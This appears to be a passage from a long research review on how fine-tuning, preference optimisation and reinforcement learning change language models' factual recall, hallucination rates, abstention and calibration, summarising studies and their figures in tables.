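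### How much of the gap training closes

Ma and Hewitt's training removed about a quarter of the errors on TriviaQA, the dataset used for training. It removed about 6% on Natural Questions and about 3% on HotpotQA. Some of the remaining errors must concern facts the model had never stored, so the training may have fixed a larger share of the recall failures than of all errors. But neither group measured whether the model had stored the facts, so we can't tell from their results how large that share was.

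It is also unclear what the model learned. Ma and Hewitt found that its reasoning after training was slightly longer but not noticeably better, and that it sometimes guessed correctly sooner. That still counts as better recall, but it gives developers little idea of how to improve recall further.

Neither group obtained a clear improvement on SimpleQA with this approach. These small models answered only about one in twenty of its questions correctly, so reinforcement learning had few right answers to reward. The models may have stored some of the other answers without being able to retrieve them, but the results for the smaller Gemmas suggest that many were missing.

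The strongest evidence that models have already stored the facts comes from GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but the training experiments by Ma and Hewitt and by Yang and colleagues used much weaker open models. A frontier model has more stored facts for training to bring out, but its developers have already trained it extensively and may have made the easiest gains. Calderon and colleagues' results therefore show how much post-training could achieve on Wikipedia facts, but we can't infer from them how much it will achieve.

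Even when this kind of training succeeds, it doesn't teach a model to abstain from questions it can't answer. Both groups' rewards still favored guessing over abstaining. The gain resembles Variant A's in the earlier invented example, except that it came from better recall rather than new facts.

Post-training can also make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), supervised fine-tuning improved a model's performance on questions from one field but lowered its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its scores on MMLU and MedMCQA, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge, held steady or rose slightly, which suggests that the model still stored many of the facts it could no longer recall. Ma and Hewitt saw a similar drop when they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA's correct answers without any reasoning. The fine-tuned model answered about 26% of the test questions correctly, compared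 with 45% for the original model when it also had to answer without reasoning.

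## What fine-tuning data can and cannot do

Supervised fine-tuning can lower a model's recall even when every example answer is correct, so it matters what the examples teach. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment, the work of turning it into an assistant, mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If that is right, a few good examples should be enough to align a model.

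"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" found that, for style, the choice of fine-tuning examples mattered more than their number. It fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. In 43% of comparisons on 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's. People also tended to prefer its answers to those from the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied prompts and better-written answers in the training data improved the model's answers, but using up to 16 times as many examples did not.

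None of these comparisons checked facts, and Hosking and colleagues found that people often miss factual errors. In one of LIMA's published samples, a user asked for an imagined eyewitness account of the Apollo 11 landing. The model described Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong, although it had named Armstrong as the first earlier in the conversation.

### More examples, better skills

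Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right and wrong answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to about 10,000 examples of school mathematics, coding, instruction following, or questions that combine several facts. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

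The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. The curve has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, but it was still rising in these experiments.

The results also show how *LIMA* could have missed this. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84% of the time. The hypothesis is about right for style but wrong for skills, since formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

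To test knowledge separately, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Each event had a direct question, such as which artist had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version that had already been trained in multi-step reasoning on older facts.

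| Model and question | Before learning the events | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base model, two-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Reasoning-trained model, direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Reasoning-trained model, two-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The direct questions were the training examples, so the two-step questions are the fairer test. Fine-tuning added usable facts, especially to the model that had been trained to reason. But that model still got 45% of the two-step questions wrong, and false accounts of the events were a major cause of errors. The experiment also used only a hundred facts, and it does not show how learning them affected the facts the model already had.

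### When the examples contain unknown facts

John Schulman predicted that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this by changing the share of examples with unknown facts while keeping the total number of examples fixed, so their result is about which examples are used rather than how many.

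The researchers first tested what PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions and answers. For each set, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories based on these answers.

| Category | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
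|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Only a random sample is ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

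The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on test questions, which covered different facts from the training questions, generally peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and its test accuracy had fallen. The fall was larger when more of the examples were unknown.

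Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to these results. If k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set, then

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

A model that had learned only known examples would score about 44%, and one that had learned only unknown examples about 29%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from the training data. In the most extreme case, 50 passes over only unknown examples, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was 56%, compared with 96% when training stopped early.

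Two simple remedies are to stop training early or to remove the unknown examples. Removing them barely reduced accuracy, even when training stopped early. Surprisingly, training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy (43.6%) than training on HighlyKnown facts (40.5%), mostly because the model got better at other facts it half knew. That is hard to describe as learning style, since fine-tuning improved the model's recall and the choice of examples determined by how much.

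"Unknown" here means only that the model never produced the answer, so it may still have stored some of these facts. Yang and colleagues found that training on such questions improved recall, probably because they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a right answer only if the model produces it. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the answer whether or not the model has stored the fact.

### Forgetting or learning to guess

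Gekhman and colleagues had tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026) found the same pattern in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained the smallest model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

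They doubt Schulman's explanation. They think the model mostly forgets rather than learns to guess, because new facts interfere with similar old ones. To test this, they taught a model which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning up to a million random labels cut it by at most 4. If the cause were a general habit of guessing or a simple shortage of storage capacity, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases.

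Partly realistic names fell in between. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the new names came closer to those of real cities. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after a model learns a new fact, the answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts.

If interference is the cause, developers can reduce it without giving up the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

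L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the usual penalty for failing to predict the example answer. L_distill measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning, and λ weights L_distill in the total. With L_distill included, the model learned the new facts almost as well and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. A cruder method, updating only the model's attention layers, also protected old facts but prevented the model from learning new ones. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, standard fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7.

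This is good evidence that forgetting causes many of the errors on facts a model used to know. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument, which also concerned questions a model could never answer. Random labels are also easy to recognise, so a model might learn to guess only about those.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model fine-tuned on unfamiliar questions can learn what their answers tend to look like, even when it can't connect each question to its answer. It then uses this pattern as a "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. As test questions became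 less familiar, the model's answers shifted towards B and C.

So a developer can choose the guess. Kang and colleagues made three versions of a TriviaQA training set:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

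The third version shows that it matters which questions get an abstention, not just how many. As Schulman and Goldberg had objected, the people writing the answers don't know which questions the model can't answer. Developers can find out by testing the model on the questions first, but they then need a different training set for each model.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. This is close to Variant B in the earlier invented example, except that the model also declined some questions it would have got right. Relabelling also removed the damage from long training, since the answers the model gave were as accurate after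 50 passes as with early stopping.

The two explanations are compatible. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can both make a model forget some of what it knew and teach it how to respond when it doesn't know the answer. *PRISM* (2026) describes a third possibility, from work by Ghosal and colleagues, in which training on poorly stored facts leads a model to ignore details of the subject and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one.

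### Keeping examples within a model's knowledge

Relabelling is harder for long answers, which usually mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. One solution is to have the model write its own training examples. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tried this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. For comparison, they also trained the model on considerably more accurate biographies, which it had written with the help of retrieved documents. The table shows the share of correct facts in the biographies the model wrote after training.

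| Model | Facts correct |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents | 35.7% |
| Preference-trained on its own biographies, ranked by a fact-checker | 41.6% |
| Preference-trained to favor biographies written with documents over its own | 23.5% |

Training on more accurate data made the model less accurate, probably because the data contained facts the model didn't know, which pushed it to write in more detail than its knowledge could support. The effect was small in supervised fine-tuning but very large in preference training.

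Lin and colleagues then applied this to a general assistant, Llama 2 70B. They kept human answers for requests such as stories, but used the model's own answers for factual questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the average biography contained 19.5 errors and 19.9 correct facts, compared with 26.8 and 21.1 after standard fine-tuning. After a preference stage that also rewarded accuracy, it contained 28.5 errors and 25.9 correct facts, compared with 35.0 and 24.6 for standard training. An automatic judge rated the two final models about equally good at following instructions. *FLAME* reduced the harm that fine-tuning did to accuracy but did not eliminate it. The base model, shown a few sample biographies, made only 13.5 errors while stating 15.3 correct facts.

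The method may not work for small models. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen 3 4B in *Stick to What You Know* and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Training a model on its own answers may reinforce any false claims they contain, as reinforcement learning also can, and a small model probably makes more false claims.

Becker and colleagues therefore checked whether the base model knew each factual claim in the human-written answers. Another model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. A rewriting model then removed the unknown claims, about a fifth of the total, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained.

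This method raised the share of supported claims from 36% to 56% on 500 requests for biographies. Most of the gain came from caution, as the new model refused 252 of the requests, compared with 4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but its supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The tradeoff was better on a broader set of topics, where unsupported claims fell by about half and supported ones by a quarter.

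In another experiment, Becker and colleagues changed only the share of known claims in the answers. Every training set had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals.

| Known claims among the factual claims in training | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same refusals taught the model to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects only when the other examples didn't teach it to answer regardless, which fits Kang and colleagues' account. Training on answers with half their claims unknown to the model was nearly as bad as training on answers with all their claims unknown, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. However, the experiment used a single small model, and the answers with no known claims were also shorter.

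Fine-tuning the same base model on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset did not solve the problem. The model became better at following instructions, but only 34% of the claims in its biographies were supported. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta has already acted on some of this evidence by aligning the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pre-training.

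### Adding facts with synthetic text

All these methods avoid adding new facts. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges et al., 2025) presents a method for adding them in bulk. A model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking them to related facts or writing quiz questions. It then applies each strategy to the document, and the resulting text becomes training data.

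They tested it on the 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia source, training Llama 3.1 8B on the relevant articles. Each method had the same budget of about 4 billion words.

| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7% |
| The articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

With Active Reading, the model answered questions from memory as well as the base model did when given the article. More text helped, but only if it was varied. The gains from paraphrases and synthetic questions levelled off as their number grew, while Active Reading was still improving results at 4 billion words. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, since the synthetic questions contained slightly more of the test answers than the Active Reading text did. The 8-billion-parameter model also learned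 more from text it had generated itself than from text generated by a 70-billion-parameter model (66% compared with 62%). This is similar to the result in *FLAME*, though here the source documents supplied the facts.

The articles made up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many, recall of the original facts dropped sharply. Recall recovered when they raised the learning rate 30-fold, so that each step changed the model more, and mixed in a large share of ordinary pre-training text. They then generated a trillion tokens from all 6 million articles, added a trillion tokens of pre-training text, and trained a model they called WikiExpert on the whole set four times, for a total of 8 trillion tokens.

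| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 7.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5% | 31.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 9.1% | 33.2% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 10.2% | 38.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 17.1% | 41.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9% | 40.0% | 82.9% |

On SimpleQA, WikiExpert beat a model fifty times its size and came close to one more than eighty times its size. But about 80% of SimpleQA's questions have a Wikipedia source, so the test suited its training data. On the other two tests, it improved much less and stayed well behind the largest models.

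WikiExpert is best described as continued pre-training, although the classification depends on how post-training is defined. Its training starts from a finished base model, so it comes after pre-training in time. But the model is still learning to predict text from documents, not learning how an assistant should answer, and the method worked at scale only once the researchers had made it more like pre-training. Its eight trillion tokens are more than half of what the K2 Team used to pre-train its largest model and about 24 times what the team used for SFT. Lin and colleagues themselves suggest adding Active Reading to pre-training or mid-training. The experiment with 4 billion words is harder to classify, but it too relied on many varied accounts of each fact, which ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't provide.

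If WikiExpert counted as post-training, it would be the best evidence that post-training can fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Classified as continued pre-training, it instead supports the view that models learn facts from large amounts of text. It also weakens the case for larger models, because an 8-billion-parameter model learned many more rare facts without gaining any parameters. A model of that size has room for all of Wikipedia by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of capacity, so better training material might help it learn even more.

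However, nothing in this training encourages a model to abstain. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of the less successful intermediate models named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

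## How hallucination changes from one training stage to the next

Fine-tuning experiments show what a particular set of examples can do, but developers train their models in several stages. To see what each stage does, researchers can save a copy of the model after each one and ask every copy the same questions. The copies share the same pre-training, so most of the difference between them should come from the later training.

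### InstructGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI made one of the first comparisons of this kind with InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the base model GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then applied reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. This training took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pre-training, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

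OpenAI measured hallucination on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time, and the InstructGPT models did so 21% of the time. OpenAI also published results for each training stage, in which the finished model's rate was slightly below 21%.

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
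|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information, tasks with a supplied text (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite popular misconceptions (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

When models worked from supplied texts, supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement and RLHF undid part of it. On TruthfulQA, supervised fine-tuning made little difference, but RLHF doubled the score. The first result concerns how well a model sticks to a text, but a reader had cited it against Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning, which was about facts from memory.

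In 2023 OpenAI reported that post-training had worsened GPT-4's calibration. According to the summary of this finding in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF make their calibration worse, even when accuracy improves.

This doesn't conflict with the InstructGPT result, because a model can make fewer errors and still become more overconfident. Suppose a base model gets 60% of questions right with 60% confidence, and after post-training it gets 70% right with 95% confidence. It now makes a quarter fewer errors, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 percentage points. Kalai and Vempala expected this trade-off in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They also saw no statistical reason for a model to keep making errors about a supplied text, since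 it can check its answer against the text. They noted that OpenAI had reduced such errors more than errors from memory.

### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how post-training affects abstention. It contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some questions have no known answer, and some rest on a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Others leave out essential information, such as a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram that doesn't include the dog's weight.

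Asking for the dog's weight counts as abstaining, as does pointing out that leopards have no wings. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was

recall = unanswerable questions on which the model abstains / all unanswerable questions

Model size had almost no effect on recall, which was 66% for the Llama 3.1 assistant with 8 billion parameters, 64% for the one with 70 billion and 68% for the one with 405 billion. This is hardly surprising, since storing more facts doesn't give a model personal details such as the weight of someone's dog.

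To isolate the effect of each training stage, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open series of models built on Llama 3.1. Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The table gives averages across the datasets, with accuracy measured on answerable questions.

| Stage | Recall, 8 billion parameters | Accuracy | Recall, 70 billion parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
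| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference optimisation raised recall by 10 points at both sizes. Raters and reward models may well give high scores to answers that correct a false premise or ask a sensible question, even though they tend to mark down doubt. RLVR then lowered recall by one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training on problems with clear-cut answers makes a model worse at handling uncertainty, though a drop this small is weak evidence.

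Post-training made the 8-billion-parameter model less likely to abstain when a question left out necessary context, a clear failure that the averages obscure. Abstention on these questions fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data may have contained too few such questions.

Training models to reason had a much larger effect. Recall was 46% for DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 70B, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it came from. It was 43% for s1.1, compared with 71% for the Qwen 2.5 model it came from. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average drop as 24%, but that is in percentage points, and the relative drop is about 35%. The two models' accuracy rose by 3 and 5 points. The reasoning models abstained less even on mathematics, where they often made up the missing information.

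The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Reasoning models don't all lose the ability to abstain to the same extent. OpenAI's o1 had an abstention recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, so some of the failures came from the models' default behavior rather than an inability to recognize when to abstain.

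### Confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each question has an answer, but its wording doesn't indicate whether a model knows that answer, as with a question about an obscure town.

"Confidence" here means the probability that a model gives to the tokens it writes, not anything it says about how sure it is. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the confidence is their geometric mean:

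p̄ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

An answer counts as confident if p̄ is at least 0.95. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 just passes, although the probability of the whole answer is only 86%.

Post-training made confident errors 10 to 35 times as common and confident right answers 1.7 to 3.6 times as common. Because both rose, the fairest comparison is the share of confident answers that were wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

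| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Wrong share of confident answers, base | Wrong share of confident answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

If a model is well calibrated, no more than 5% of its confident answers should be wrong. All the base models met this standard, but none of the post-trained ones did.

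Huang and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints with 8 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Each stage made the model more confident and its confidence less reliable. The pattern was less consistent in a second series, built on Mistral 7B, where confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned model wrote full sentences instead of bare names, and less predictable words such as "official" lowered the average probability. With a threshold of 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341. The measure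 therefore depends partly on how a model phrases its answers.

### How far to trust the counts

Huang and colleagues graded answers by looking for an accepted name in the text, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded unusually. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed 493 of them, so this probably has little effect on the results.

The paper's inconsistent figures are a bigger problem. For Qwen3 8B, the main comparison gives 50 confident errors before post-training and 1,768 after, while a test of prompt formats gives 92 and 924. Accuracy falls by about 8 to 11 points after post-training in the main comparison but rises in a breakdown by dataset. Confident errors increase at least tenfold in both comparisons, so the direction of the change is credible. But the conflicting accuracy figures leave it unclear whether the post-trained models made more errors in total.

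Some of the increase comes from the chat format, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three post-trained models questions without these markers.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

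They conclude that changes to the models' parameters cause most of the overconfidence, but removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The test also isn't fully controlled, because the base models' prompt included two sample questions with answers and the bare prompt had none.

Other evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models, whether or not the chat format was used. The format also has its own effect, because models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it.

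### Why training sharpens confidence

Training can make a model both more accurate and more overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and these are also the chances that each is right. If it picks answers at random with those probabilities, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always picks the likelier answer, it is right 70% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward therefore pushes the probability of the likelier answer towards 100%, even though that answer is still wrong 30% of the time.

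In principle, supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this effect. It penalises a model according to the probability the model gave to the example answer. Over many similar questions, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this reasoning to predict where calibration will fail. In one series of Mistral 7B models, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated.

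Huang and colleagues trace the problem in DPO to its loss function. Let Δ measure how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. For each pair of answers, the loss and its slope are

L = −ln σ(βΔ)

dL/dΔ = −β × σ(−βΔ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a positive constant. The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even if the model has no information about either answer. But the slope approaches zero as the gap grows, and the effects of similar pairs can cancel out when raters disagree about them.

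A little DPO did almost no harm to Mistral 7B, but scaling it up made the model worse. Huang and colleagues took the post-trained model, which made 1,615 confident errors, and trained it further on 3,000 preference pairs. It made 1,630 confident errors after one pass and 2,409 after eight, by which point its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped the gap between preferred and rejected answers, and set the cap lower where the model was uncertain, it made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy.

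These errors are hard to detect from a model's answers alone. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the same questions, the models repeated the false answer about 68% of the time. But a probe reading the internal activity of a late layer of Mistral 7B ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time in the base model and 79% after ten passes of DPO. So the training changed how confident the output was without erasing the signal a model would need to abstain.

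### Whether calibration always gets worse

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result. Post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base models at every size tested and under three measures of confidence. Huang and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen3 models much worse. Both used expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N answers into groups by confidence. If group m has n_m answers, then

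ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in group m − average confidence in group m|

By this measure, Huang and colleagues found that the error of Qwen3 8B rose from 0.04 to 0.40.

The choice of confidence score could explain much of the conflict. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 scores across six models and three datasets before and after supervised fine-tuning. The change in calibration depended on the score, and was sometimes considerable after one extra pass through the data. A claim that post-training "hurts calibration" therefore means little without specifying the score.

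The order of the stages may matter too. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3 4B on identical data by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of only 0.034, while the other two methods kept sharpening the model's confidence. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so later supervised fine-tuning can apparently repair some of the damage to calibration. The K2 Team happened to use this order for its largest model.

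### Whether preference training adds errors

We can't tell from changes in a model's confidence whether it states more falsehoods. In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues observed that conventional alignment doesn't make models more accurate and often leads them to state more falsehoods.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of seven instruction-tuned models. The rate is the share of answers that a judge model scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. It fell in the other two models, from 42% to 30% and from 43% to 40%. Those two had the highest initial rates, so standard DPO may help models that hallucinate often and slightly harm those that hallucinate less.

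Choosing more factual training answers reduces hallucination somewhat. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), this lowered Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate in long answers by 1 point with supervised fine-tuning and 8.5 points with DPO. A reinforcement learning reward designed for factuality lowered the rate most.

### Different recipes for reasoning models

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. The researchers grouped the models by training recipe and measured accuracy without search. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

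| Recipe | Comparisons | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full recipe reduces hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. The evidence for the full recipe is weaker than it looks, because only one of the four comparisons tests a model against its own base model. That model, GLM-4-Z1-32B, gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. Two other comparisons use an ordinary assistant from the same developer, because the reasoning model's actual starting point was unavailable or too expensive to run. The fourth compares Qwen3 32B with its thinking switched on and off, which measures the effect of thinking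 rather than training.

Lower accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean more false answers. DeepMath-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, repeated the same flawed line of thought in 18% of its failures on SimpleQA, compared with 6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. In one example, it repeated an invented quotation until it reached its length limit, without ever giving an answer. Such a failure lowers accuracy as much as a confident false answer, but a user can easily notice it.

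The recipe does help to interpret the drop in abstention on unanswerable questions. DeepSeek made R1 Distill Llama 70B by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Its 20-point drop in recall is therefore evidence about imitating reasoning, not about reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning carries separate risks, since Atmakuru and Goyal found that rewarding only final answers makes models memorise their own false statements.)

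The same two models can rank differently depending on the test. Yao and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA (28.5% compared with 23.8%), but *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that R1 hallucinated more than V3 on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, while TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats misconceptions and HaluEval tests whether it can judge proposed answers. R1 could be better at recall but worse at the other tasks.

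### OpenAI's o1 and o3

The best-known sign of trouble came from OpenAI's own results for o3 and o4-mini, the reasoning models it released in April 2025. On PersonQA, o3 gave wrong answers twice as often as the earlier o1. The table's other columns are calculated from the figures OpenAI published for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly | Right, as share of answers given |
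|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% | 64% |
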